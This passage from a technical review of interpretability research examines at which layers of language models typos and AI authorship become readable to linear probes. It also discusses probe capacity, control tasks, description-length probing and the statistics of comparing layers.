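To find out what these neurons do, Tsuji and colleagues identified them using 100 definitions, then set their output to zero on the remaining definitions. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The table gives the resulting accuracy for five of the ten models.

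| Model | Clean: all neurons | Clean: random off | Clean: typo neurons off | Typo: all neurons | Typo: random off | Typo: typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
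| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but they aren't specific to typos. Without them, Gemma 2 2B loses 13 percentage points of accuracy on definitions with typos and 16 points on clean ones. In seven of the ten models, the loss on clean text was at least as large as the loss on text with typos. The exceptions were three of the four Qwen models, which lost somewhat more on text with typos. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the neurons probably also process grammar or word structure in general.

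A high score also doesn't show that a neuron helps repair the typo, because the method can't distinguish neurons that fix typos from neurons that typos disrupt, as Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge. They compared definitions that the Gemma 2 models still answered correctly with definitions where the typo led to a wrong answer. In the 9B and 27B models, more of the typo neurons were in the early layers when the answer was wrong. When the answer was right, all three models had more of them between about 20% and 40% of the way through their layers. This suggests that some of the early response reflects disruption by the typo, while neurons in slightly later layers help repair it.

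Repairing a misspelled word doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When the definition of "gruel" contained "porzridge", Gemma 2 9B answered "porridge". The model had evidently recovered the intended word, but it gave that word as its answer instead of "gruel".

The same study looked for attention heads that behave differently when there is a typo. The most distinctive ones spread their attention more widely over the text. In Gemma 2 2B, switching them off did more harm than switching off random heads, but in the two larger Gemma models it did less. These results don't necessarily conflict with the importance of a single head in Llama-3.2-1B. The study compared typos with split words, and a head that joins word pieces should respond in much the same way to "you" and "neg" as to "y" and "oung", so the comparison would largely hide it.

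The neurons in the last fifth of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 are the best published support for a late response to typos, but they don't show that a probe would fail in earlier layers. The score uses raw activation values, so a layer with larger values overall can supply more of the top 0.5% without separating typos any better. A probe can also combine small differences across thousands of neurons, even if none of those neurons ranks near the top. The score also includes the position just before the answer, so some late neurons may respond to a change in the predicted answer rather than to the typo.

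### From the misspelled word to the end of the text

A typo strongly changes the activation at its own token, but *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) finds that the disturbance mostly fades within about ten tokens. A probe at the last token of a longer text therefore depends on whatever attention carries there from the typo.

Some information about typos does reach a model's activations. *What gives you away* (2026), a study published on an internet forum, used probes that estimate a user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From 48 neutral messages, the study created 520 pairs that each differed in a single respect, such as an emoji, slang or more complex grammar. Adding typos lowered the predicted education level in 8% of cases. Writing everything in lower case or leaving out punctuation lowered it in 7%, while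 changing American to British spelling had almost no effect.

The ten kinds of edit had only about 50 pairs each on average, so 8% probably means a handful of messages. The probe's output shows only that typos move the activation in the direction that the probe associates with less education. The model might not represent the typos separately, or use the education estimate when it answers.

The study then used activation patching to follow the information through the network. For each kind of edit, it patched the ten pairs with the largest effect, layer by layer, and measured how much of the difference in the probe's output remained. In early layers, the difference depended mainly on the edited words. In later layers, the information spread to other positions and eventually reached the last token. The median layer for this transition was around 16 for emojis and explicit statements about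 the user, but around 6 for expanded contractions ("I'm" to "I am").

We have no corresponding figure for typos, so we can't say when information about them reaches the last token. The figure for contractions is also less informative than it looks, because expanding them had almost no effect on any of the five probes. Still, information about two small edits can apparently reach the last token ten layers apart. A curve measured there may therefore tell us more about how information travels to that token than about when the model first responded to the edited word.

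### Three things a typo probe might measure

These experiments cover more than one feature. A probe might test whether a particular token has an error, which word the writer intended, or whether the writer tends to make errors. Probe accuracy could vary across layers in a different way for each feature.

To detect an error at a token, a probe has to distinguish "youneg" from real words at the position of "neg". Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with words and nonwords comes closest to this, and its accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 6. When a probe is trained on texts with and without typos, the labels usually describe the whole text and don't mark where the typos are.

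A probe for the intended word should give "youneg" and "young" the same label, whereas an error probe should give them different labels. If the activation at "neg" increasingly resembled that of "young", the probe for the intended word would improve while the error probe might get worse. A model that repairs typos well could therefore make them harder to detect at their own position. Nikolaou and colleagues found that different prompts keep different activations, so the error would still leave some trace, but a linear probe might not be able to use it.

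A writer's tendency to make errors is a property of the whole document, so the probe has to infer it from several words, which limits its accuracy at every layer. Suppose half of writers are careful and make one typo per 100 words, the other half are careless and make four, and errors occur independently. In a 25-word message, the chance of no typos is e^(−0.25), or 78%, for a careful writer and e^(−1), or 37%, for a careless one. Even with a perfect count of typos, the best rule is to call everyone with a typo careless and everyone else careful, which is right 71% of the time. With 200 words, the expected numbers of typos are 2 and 8, and the best rule (five or more typos means careless) is right about 92% of the time.

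A probe for careless typing could rely on cues other than typos, such as missing capitals, informal words or short sentences, which often accompany it. The education probe in *What gives you away* seems to combine cues in this way. A late rise in such a probe might come from any of these cues, or from the model combining them, so it wouldn't show that the misspelled words themselves only became readable in the later layers.

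### Are typos readable only near the output?

No published layer-by-layer linear probe appears to show that typos are readable only in the last layers. The closest published measurement, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, is evidence against this pattern.

Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, so a typo can either produce another valid syllable or break the block apart. The study altered between 5% and 25% of the syllables in a set of 176 exam-style questions by repeating, deleting, replacing or swapping letters, and also tested questions with missing spaces. It measured how well the activations at the last token of each input separated clean from misspelled questions, using the ratio of distance to spread described earlier. The selected peaks were at layer 10 of EXAONE-3.5-2.4B, layer 9 of EXAONE-3.5-7.8B,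 layer 9 of A.X-3.1-Light and layer 18 of Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so the deepest of these peaks is halfway through the network.

The study also trained a linear probe at each of these layers. Each probe learned from three of the four kinds of letter error and was tested on the fourth, in different questions. The average AUC was between 0.905 and 0.943. It was 0.79 to 0.85 when only 5% of the syllables were wrong and at least 0.98 when 25% were wrong. The probes apparently recognised something that different kinds of typo have in common, and the last token contained enough of this information for them to detect it by the first third or the middle of the network.

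How easily typos could be detected depended heavily on the type of error. Swapped letters, which break the syllable block apart, were easiest to detect. Deletions of a syllable's final letter were hardest, since they always leave another valid syllable. Activations for text with missing spaces were barely separable from those for correct text, although missing spaces account for about half of the errors in a large collection of real Korean input. A probe trained mainly on missing spaces might have led to a very different conclusion about when typos become readable.

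An AUC above 0.9 in the middle of the network shows that typos are readable well before the output, at least for these models and this kind of text. The study trained a linear probe only at the selected layer of each model, so it doesn't show how probe performance changes with depth. The separation could also begin before the layer where its measure peaks. The models are fairly small, with at most 7.8 billion parameters.

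The English experiments point in the same direction but don't settle the question. Nonwords become distinguishable in the early layers of Llama2-7B, and the intended word is often recoverable by the middle layers, but neither result comes from a linear probe for typos. The neurons in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 show that a strong late response can accompany one in the middle layers. A typo curve could therefore still stay at chance until the last few layers for a particular model, read position and set of texts, but this is so far a reported observation that needs explaining, not an established property of language models.

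## Why would a surface pattern become readable only in the last layers?

If a typo probe stays at chance until the last few layers, the typo probably barely shows in the earlier activations, and something about the last layers makes it easier to find. At least five things could delay the rise in accuracy: the position the probe reads, averaging over many tokens, the way the model prepares its output, fine-tuning, and the scale of the activations.

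### The trace may reach the last token late

If the attention heads that copy information about a typo to the last token are in late layers, the accuracy of a probe on the last token will rise only in late layers, even though a probe on the misspelled word would have succeeded in much earlier ones.

David and colleagues measured how far a typo's effect spreads. In 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard and calculated the angle between the activations for the clean and misspelled versions. At the typo's own token, the average angle was between 43° and 56° in three models, with no trend across the depths they measured, which began at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the typo was ten tokens before the end of the prompt, the angle at the last token was only 4.7° at layer 31. Two different prompts were 34.6° apart on average, so a last-token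 probe has to detect a change about a seventh as large as the usual difference between prompts.

The large angle at the typo itself doesn't prove that a probe could recognise a typo there, because replacing one correct word with another would also change the activation's direction.

The idea that the trace arrives late has less support. In Llama, less than 15% of the original disturbance was left after about ten tokens at both layer 8 and layer 31, so the later layers did not visibly carry more of it forward. The Korean results in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* also suggest early arrival. The study put typos only in the exam questions and placed the answer choices after them. The trace presumably had to travel across all the choices to reach the last token, yet the gap between clean and misspelled questions at that token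 peaked no later than the middle of the network.

To test this explanation, a researcher could train a second probe at the last piece of the misspelled word, using correctly spelled versions of the same words for comparison. If the read position causes the delay, this probe should succeed in the early layers, and the last-token probe should succeed earlier when the typo is closer to the end of the text. The first result seems likely because Kaplan and colleagues' word and nonword classifier improved between layers 2 and 6 at the last piece of the word.

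### A few typos can vanish in an average

Averaging over all tokens avoids the wait for attention, but it makes a rare signal much weaker. Suppose that the tokens' scores along the probe's direction are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, and that a typo raises the score of its token by δ. With k typo tokens in a text of n tokens,

shift of the average = kδ / n

standard deviation of the average = 1 / √n

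d′ = kδ / √n

Suppose a text of 400 tokens contains 3 typo tokens, each with a score shifted by 4 standard deviations. A probe would classify one such token correctly about 98% of the time. But the average score over the text moves by only 3 × 4 / 400 = 0.03. The standard deviation of that average is 1/√400 = 0.05, so d′ is 0.6 and the best threshold classifies 62% of texts correctly. If the scores of any two tokens have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average grows to 0.11 and accuracy falls to 55%, which can't be distinguished from chance with 100 test texts.

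In this example, the highest token score works far better than the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 400 independent scores in a clean text is typically about 2.9. With three typos it is typically about 4.8, and a threshold of 3.7 classifies about 95% of texts correctly. Real text would be harder to classify, because an unusual surname or a product code might score as high as a typo.

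Dilution lowers the whole curve, so something else must strengthen the signal in the last layers to produce a late rise. The model may spread a weak trace over many tokens, for example by representing the whole text as sloppy. A small shift at every token can then change the average more than three large ones, as it does for AI vocabulary. A probe on the average could therefore miss the typos themselves but succeed once a later layer represents the style of the text.

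The number of typos mattered in the Korean study too. In EXAONE-3.5-2.4B, raising the share of wrong syllables from 5% to 25% increased the probe's d′ from about 1.1 to 3.0. That is a factor of 2.7, whereas the formula for averages predicts a factor of five. The formula may not apply here, because this probe read the last token.

If dilution is responsible, the onset layer should be earlier when the texts contain more typos or when the same typos appear in shorter texts. It should also be earlier when the researcher uses the highest token score instead of the average, even though the model hasn't changed.

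### The last layers prepare exact tokens

Spelling matters again near the output, where a text generator has to predict one exact token. Tsuji and colleagues cite earlier work by Elhage and others, which found that late layers turn words back into the tokens that earlier layers had joined, a step called retokenization. In a text full of typos, the next word is more likely to contain a typo too, so a good prediction has to allow for one.

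Suppose a careful writer misspells 1 word in 100 and a careless one misspells 4. The probability that the next word is misspelled is only three percentage points higher for the careless writer, but the odds are about four times as high, a difference of 1.4 in log-odds. The model's last step computes each token's score as a linear function of the normalised activation, and differences between these scores are log-odds. So if the model makes many misspelled continuations more likely by about the same factor, the last activation should shift in a consistent direction, which a linear probe can detect.

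A typo can also affect the output because the model comments on it. When David and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of "Crance", it first suggested that the user had meant France, whereas it answered the correctly spelled question directly. The two answers start with different words, so the activation that predicts the first word must differ between the two prompts by the last layer.

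Tsuji and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 repair typos mostly during retokenization and Gemma 2 mostly while joining word pieces, because many of each model's typo neurons are at that stage. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it. The task was to name a correctly spelled word, so it didn't require the models to prepare misspelled output.

Jiang and colleagues found that the activations of ordinary generative models turned most sharply 78% of the way through the network, which is compatible with a late change of task. But they also measured 12 models built on text generators and trained to produce vectors for comparing texts. The activations of these models turned most sharply even later, at 89%, although the models are no longer meant to predict the next token. Preparing exact tokens therefore can't be the only cause of a late change.

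If this explanation is right, the late rise should appear in ordinary text generators, including ones that nobody has trained to detect anything, and it should depend on what the model is about to write. A researcher could test this by putting the same texts into two prompts, one asking the model to continue the text and the other asking for a single-letter answer. Only the first should produce the late rise, because the model would need to predict typos only when continuing the text. The Korean prompts asked for a single letter, and typos separated the activations most clearly in layers well before the last ones.

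A late probe might also detect that a typo has led the model to a wrong answer. The Korean study checked for this at the layer it selected in each model. Misspelled questions shifted the activations in the same general direction whether or not the model answered correctly, so the signal was not just a sign of a wrong answer. A late typo signal would need the same check.

### A detector's training may make typos useful

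Fine-tuning an AI-text detector repurposes its last layers to separate human from AI writing. Typos help with this if people make more of them than AI models do. The Pangram texts that Masrour and colleagues studied include writing by English learners from the website Lang-8, which probably contains many errors. Training could therefore strengthen information about typos near the output.

The typo probe might succeed without any separate information about spelling. Masrour and colleagues found that towards the end of the detector, two directions contain most of the variation in the activations. If one of them mainly separates human from AI text, and texts with typos tend to lie on the human side, a typo probe could score above chance by using the detector's classification of the text as human or AI.

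Fine-tuning seems to change the final layers most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models with 1 to 32 billion parameters before and after training on example responses. The similarity between the two versions' activations declines with depth and drops sharply in the final layers. Some of this decline would occur even if training changed every layer equally, because differences carry forward from layer to layer and can add up. But the weights also changed more in the final layers, which this accumulation can't explain.

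*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) also found that weight changes from fine-tuning grow towards the upper layers, but the changes most closely related to better performance were in the middle layers. Fine-tuning could therefore create a typo feature in the middle layers too.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found traces of training in the middle layer of models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as learning false facts about baking. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each of 33 fine-tuned models and its original version, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Even so, the difference often revealed the subject of the training. For one of the baking models, it corresponded to words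 such as "culinary". Mixing unrelated texts into the training data greatly reduced the effect. A detector also learns a narrow task, but from texts on many subjects, so it is unclear how strong a trace its training would leave.

Comparing whole activations can also miss a change in a single feature. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that activations before and after fine-tuning had a very high cosine similarity. But they differed considerably when split into more specific features by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation with a few active features. Which features changed depended on the task and the layer. A detector could therefore gain a typo feature during fine-tuning even though its whole activations stay almost the same.

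None of these studies tested typos. A late signal doesn't require fine-tuning. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for the individual numbers in BERT's activations that best distinguish AI from human text. They took the activations at the marker before the text, in all 12 layers, and did not fine-tune BERT. For text from instruction-tuned AI models, which were trained further to follow instructions, 30 to 36% of the numbers they found consistently were in the last layer, compared with the 8% expected from an equal distribution. For text from AI models without that training, the share was below 14%. Fine-tuning can't have caused the concentration in BERT's last layer, but these figures don't show where authorship first becomes readable.

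The clearest test is to run the same typo probe on the detector and its base model. If fine-tuning causes the late rise, the base model shouldn't show it. A second test would compare texts with and without typos that get about the same score from the detector. If the probe's accuracy then falls to chance, it was probably picking up the detector's verdict rather than the typos.

### The probe may not treat all layers equally

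A late rise could also come from the way researchers fit the probe. An L2 penalty restricts a probe more when the activations are smaller. If one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's but otherwise identical, a probe can make the same predictions with weights one tenth the size, which reduces the penalty to a hundredth. Activations often get larger with depth, so a fixed penalty strength λ can restrict probes in early layers much more than those in late layers.

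A strong penalty can hide a weak feature when a few numbers vary far more than the rest. Imagine an activation with two independent numbers, A and B, and suppose that typos raise both by 1. A has a standard deviation of 10 because it also varies with the topic, while B has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear rule relies almost entirely on B:

d′ = √( (1/10)² + (1/0.5)² ) ≈ 2.0

This is an AUC of about 0.92. But a very strong penalty pushes the weights towards the difference between the class averages, which is the same for A and B. A probe that weights them equally gets

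d′ = 2 / √(10² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.2

and its AUC is only 0.56. If a late layer reduces the standard deviation of A from 10 to 1, the AUC of this probe jumps to 0.90. The best rule improves only from 0.92 to 0.94, and the typos still raise both numbers by exactly 1. The late rise would then say almost nothing about typos.

Dividing each number by its standard deviation solves the problem in this example, and the Korean study did this before training its probes. It works less well when the unwanted variation is spread over many correlated numbers. More training texts can help in that case, because the probe can learn which combinations of numbers to ignore.

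The Korean results also show that a probe can detect typos even when a few other directions account for most of the variation in activations. For deleted final letters in Qwen3-4B, the squared distance between the average clean and misspelled activations was only 2% of the total spread, yet the probe had an AUC of 0.843. Unrelated variation in later layers could lower this ratio without making typos harder for a probe to detect, so the ratio's peaks in the middle layers don't rule out equally good or better probes near the output.

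If measurement causes the delay, the onset should move to an earlier layer when researchers rescale the activations, choose λ separately at each layer or train the probes on more texts, even with the model, the texts and the read position unchanged.

### Which explanations fit together

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Dilution can also affect a probe at the last token, because attention computes a weighted average. If a head gives equal weight to 400 tokens, each typo token contributes only 1/400 of the head's output at the last position. In a detector, dilution could hide the typos in the early layers until the fine-tuned last layers spread a signal for human writing across the whole text. A probe on the average over all tokens would then give a curve that stays flat and rises late, even if a probe at the misspelled word could detect the typo by layer 5.

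The best-supported explanations for a weak signal in the early layers are the position the probe reads from and dilution from averaging over tokens. Local traces of a typo fade quickly, and the loss from averaging follows from simple arithmetic. But neither explains why the signal would improve only in the last layers, and in the Korean models typos can be readable at the last token by the middle of the network. For a detector, the best candidate for explaining the late improvement is fine-tuning, which can train the last layers to use typos and changes those layers most. For an ordinary text generator, it is more plausible that the signal improves because the last layers prepare the exact tokens to output, though the evidence for both explanations is indirect.

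Measurement is the explanation to rule out first, because rescaling needs only the activations the researcher already has. If the late rise remains after rescaling, probing at the misspelled word would test whether the read position explains it, and taking the highest token score would test whether dilution does. If the rise remains after these checks but is absent in the base model, that would suggest fine-tuning as the cause. If the base model shows it too, the next step would be to change what the model has to write.

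## Could the probe be learning the feature by itself?

A probe has its own weights and its own labelled examples, so part of its success may come from what it learned in training rather than from anything the network computed. Testing on held-out texts rules out the possibility that the probe merely memorised its training texts, but it may still have learned a general rule that the network never computed. This is quite likely for authorship in the early layers, where the activations identify the words and the probe can learn from the labels which ones AI models overuse.

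A probe's capacity affects the layer at which a feature first seems to appear. In the XOR example, a linear probe succeeds only at layer 20, where the model multiplies the two numbers. A small neural network used as the probe can do the multiplication itself, so it would succeed at layer 3, as soon as both numbers have reached the read position. Too little capacity can make a feature seem to appear later than it does, for example when a very strong regularization penalty hides a weak feature until a late layer.

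### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured capacity with a task that the network can't have learned. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 labels. The matching control task works as follows:

1. For every distinct word, draw one of the 45 labels at random, with common labels more likely.
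2. Give the word that label wherever it occurs, regardless of the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on these labels.
4. Subtract its held-out accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. The difference is called selectivity.

The random labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can predict them only by memorising the label for each word. It can do no better than chance on words that were missing from the training sentences.

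With about 40,000 training sentences and the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A neural network with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points on the real labels are poor evidence that it extracted more grammar from the activations. Reducing the network to 10 hidden units barely changed its accuracy on the real labels but raised its selectivity to 16.6. The linear probe's 71.2% on random labels shows that linear probes can memorise a lot too.

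Memorising also gets harder with depth. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy on real labels fell slightly, from 97.2% to 96.6%, while selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. Memorisation may therefore raise the probe's accuracy more in early layers than in later ones. Even if accuracy on AI authorship starts high and rises only slowly across layers, the probe could be gradually shifting from words it memorised to features the network computed.

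This shortcut helps an authorship probe much more than a typo probe. Words such as "utilizing" recur across texts, so a probe that has learned them in training can use them on new texts. Most misspellings, apart from common ones such as "recieve", are rare, so having memorised "youneg" doesn't help a probe when the next text contains "yuong". The probe's own learning could therefore make authorship readable in early layers without doing the same for typos, which would help explain the gap between the two curves that seemed puzzling.

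Control tasks need some adaptation before they can test whether the probe is learning the feature by itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as random labels for inputs, and takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation itself encodes the property. But a text usually occurs only once in a collection. If every text gets its own random label, any probe will score at chance on held-out texts, whatever its capacity, and selectivity will just be accuracy on the real task minus chance.

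A more informative control for authorship would give every word in the vocabulary a random score and label each text by whether the average score of its words is above the median. A probe that predicts these labels for new texts can learn an arbitrary word list from its training examples. If that probe did as well as the authorship probe at layer 2, we would learn very little about the network from the authorship result at that layer.

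*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapts its controls in a similar way. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed, and patching succeeds more often with activations from early positions. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat this second control's AUC by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than the position.

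The representation can also contribute to a high control score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by this measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation can't help with a random task. Random labels depend on word identity, which activations contain, so control accuracy reflects both the probe and the layer.

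### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Instead of restricting the probe, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it needs. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends them in S blocks, where the first i blocks contain t(i) labels in total. After each block, both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. The total length of this "online" code is

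L = t(1) · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where K is the number of classes, p_i is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1.

Suppose 400 texts each have one of two labels, and we send the labels in blocks that end at 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 texts. The first 25 labels take 1 bit each. At one layer, the probe learns the rule from those 25 texts, and each remaining label takes only 0.15 bits, for a total of 25 + 375 × 0.15, or about 81 bits. At another layer, the probe learns slowly, and the later blocks take 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.15 bits per label, for a total of 25 + 25 + 40 + 50 + 30 = 170 bits. The two probes do equally well on the last block, so a plot of their final scores would show no difference between the layers.

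Voita and Titov's other method, variational coding, adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σ log₂ p(y | h) ]

Here α is the weight distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far apart the two are. E averages over weights drawn from β. A complicated probe needs a β further from α, so its description is longer. The two methods gave similar results.

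The table shows Voita and Titov's results for ELMo with a neural-network probe. Code lengths are for the online method, in thousands of bits. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity | Code length, real | Code length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 96 | 515 |
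| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 | 115 | 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate for random labels than for real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to encode. Code length therefore distinguished real labels from random ones where accuracy was misleading. It was also more stable, since changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy but not by code length.

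But selectivity and code length point to different layers. Selectivity is highest at layer 2, where it is harder for the probe to rely on word identity, and code length is shortest at layer 1, where the real labels are easiest to learn. Both criteria are reasonable, so even in a two-layer network, which layer best represents parts of speech depends on the measure. The layer at which a 32-layer network first registers AI authorship is unlikely to be better defined.

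Code length would still be useful for the authorship curve, because it can keep falling after accuracy reaches its ceiling. But it wouldn't show whether the network or the probe had worked out the rule, because a short list of typical AI words is easy to learn and would also give a short code.

### The argument for the best available probe

Pimentel and colleagues argue that we should stop restricting probes and always use the one that performs best. If probing is meant to estimate the mutual information between the activations X and the labels Y, then any probe q gives a lower bound:

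I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | X)

where H_q(Y | X) is the probe's cross-entropy. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy, so its bound is closer to the true value. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

They also object to control tasks, which use random labels. The ideal solution to such a task is a lookup table with a label for each known word and the most common label as the default for the rest. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memory is part of knowing a language.

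Instead, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with fixed word vectors, which ignore the sentence. For each estimate they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was negative, down to −4.2% of the original uncertainty in Turkish. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. So even these powerful probes missed some of the information in BERT's vectors. The researchers attribute this to limited training data.

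Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that an ideal probe would give a nearly flat curve across layers, and that any rise would reflect the limits of the probe or its training data. They are right about information in this sense, but an onset layer describes how easy a feature is to extract. A linear probe is a sensible way to measure that, provided that we don't treat its onset as the layer where the information first appeared.

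A stronger probe is still worth adding as a second curve. If it detected typos at layer 5 while the linear probe stayed at chance until layer 28, the information would have been at the read position by layer 5, but in a form that a linear rule couldn't use. If both stayed at chance, the signal could be missing from that position or too weak for the probes to learn from the available training texts.

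### Random weights and input embeddings

Another way to test what the probe contributes is to train it on activations from an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang did this with a linear probe, using ELMo's word embeddings as the network's input. The probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, close to the 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was much lower (20.6 compared with 31.4).

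In a separate experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings but randomised the weights above them. Accuracy was 91.3% on the embeddings, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer. So about two thirds of the improvement over the embeddings required no learned processing, apparently because mixing in information from neighbouring words was enough. The second random layer did no better than the first, and its code length was the same.

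This baseline would be especially useful for authorship probes at the last token. Attention with random weights would probably spread fairly evenly over the text, so even an untrained model should bring something like an average of the words to the last position. If a random version of Llama-3-8B showed much the same rise over the first five layers, the rise would reflect the mixing of tokens rather than any learned analysis of style. The embedding baseline shows how well a probe can do before any mixing. On Laubrock's chat messages, a probe on the embeddings did as well as probes deep in the network.

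### 400 texts in 5,120 dimensions

Masrour and colleagues trained each authorship probe on 400 texts, with 5,120 numbers per text. To label all of them correctly, the probe needs weights that satisfy

w · h_i + b = 1 for every AI text, and −1 for every human text

Fitting the probe to 400 texts means solving 400 equations with 5,121 unknowns. Unless the activations line up in some special way, a solution exists for any labels, including ones chosen by tossing a coin. Under the same condition, this remains true for up to 5,121 texts, and at 10,242 texts a linear rule could still fit half of all possible labellings. Perfect training accuracy on 400 texts is therefore not evidence that the probe has found anything related to authorship.

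The published accuracies are informative because they were measured on held-out texts, but they are imprecise because there were only 100 of them. With 83 correct out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.89. Even the lower end is far above chance, so authorship is clearly readable after layer 2. The probe at layer 24 could still make mistakes despite its perfect score. If its true error rate were 3%, it would get all 100 texts right with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The upper limit of the 95% interval for its error rate is about 3% if one-sided and about 4% if two-sided.

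These intervals account only for the uncertainty from the choice of test texts. Training on a different 400 texts would give a somewhat different probe, which adds more uncertainty. The charts that accompany the study already show 5,000 documents, and testing on 4,500 of them would narrow the interval around 0.83 to about one percentage point either way.

It is harder to say how many training texts would be enough. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a general bound on how far a trained probe can fall short of the best possible one. For activations with 4,096 numbers, the paper gives a figure of about 40,000 examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05. But this figure assumes 2³² × 4,097 possible probes, when there are (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷, because each of the 4,097 weights can take 2³² values. With the larger count, the same bound requires more than 70 million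 examples. This kind of worst-case guarantee is no use for planning a study. It is more informative to train the probe on increasing numbers of texts and see where its score levels off, as Quaremba and colleagues did.

### Exact layers and best layers

Comparing two layers is more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because both probes classify the same texts. Zhu and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the texts on which the probes disagree. If the later probe corrects b of the earlier one's errors and makes c new ones,

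χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.90 at layer 10 to 0.94 at layer 12 because the later probe corrects six errors and makes two new ones. Then χ² = 4²/8 = 2, so the rise could easily be chance. Detecting a difference of this size 80% of the time would take about 400 test texts. The rise from 0.83 to 1.0 is different, because the later probe corrected 17 errors and made none, which gives χ² = 17.

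So the Pangram curve is evidence of a real improvement between layers 2 and 24, but it doesn't show that authorship detection is complete at layer 24. If the true accuracy were 0.98 at every probed layer from 16 onwards, each of those probes would have a 13% chance of getting all 100 texts right. The first perfect score could then come at layer 16, layer 24 or much later by luck.

Choosing the best of many layers makes the reported score too high. If 20 probes all had a true accuracy of 0.90 and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.95 on average with 100 test texts. Neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this bias. If the probes' scores had a correlation of 0.8, the best would average about 0.925. The bias is small compared with the gap between 0.83 and chance, but large enough to create a false peak where the curve is flat.

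Testing many layers can also produce a false onset. Suppose a typo probe is at chance at every layer, and we call the first layer where it scores at least 0.59 on 100 texts the onset. Each layer has only a 4% chance of passing, but with 20 independent layers the chance of at least one false onset is about 60%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the measured onset of a weak feature. Even at 0.59, a layer with a true accuracy of 0.58 would be missed more than half the time. It is safer to choose the layer on one set of texts and report its score on another, or to fix the depth in advance, as Laubrock did by reporting probes two thirds of the way through the network.

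### What the checks on authorship probes rule out

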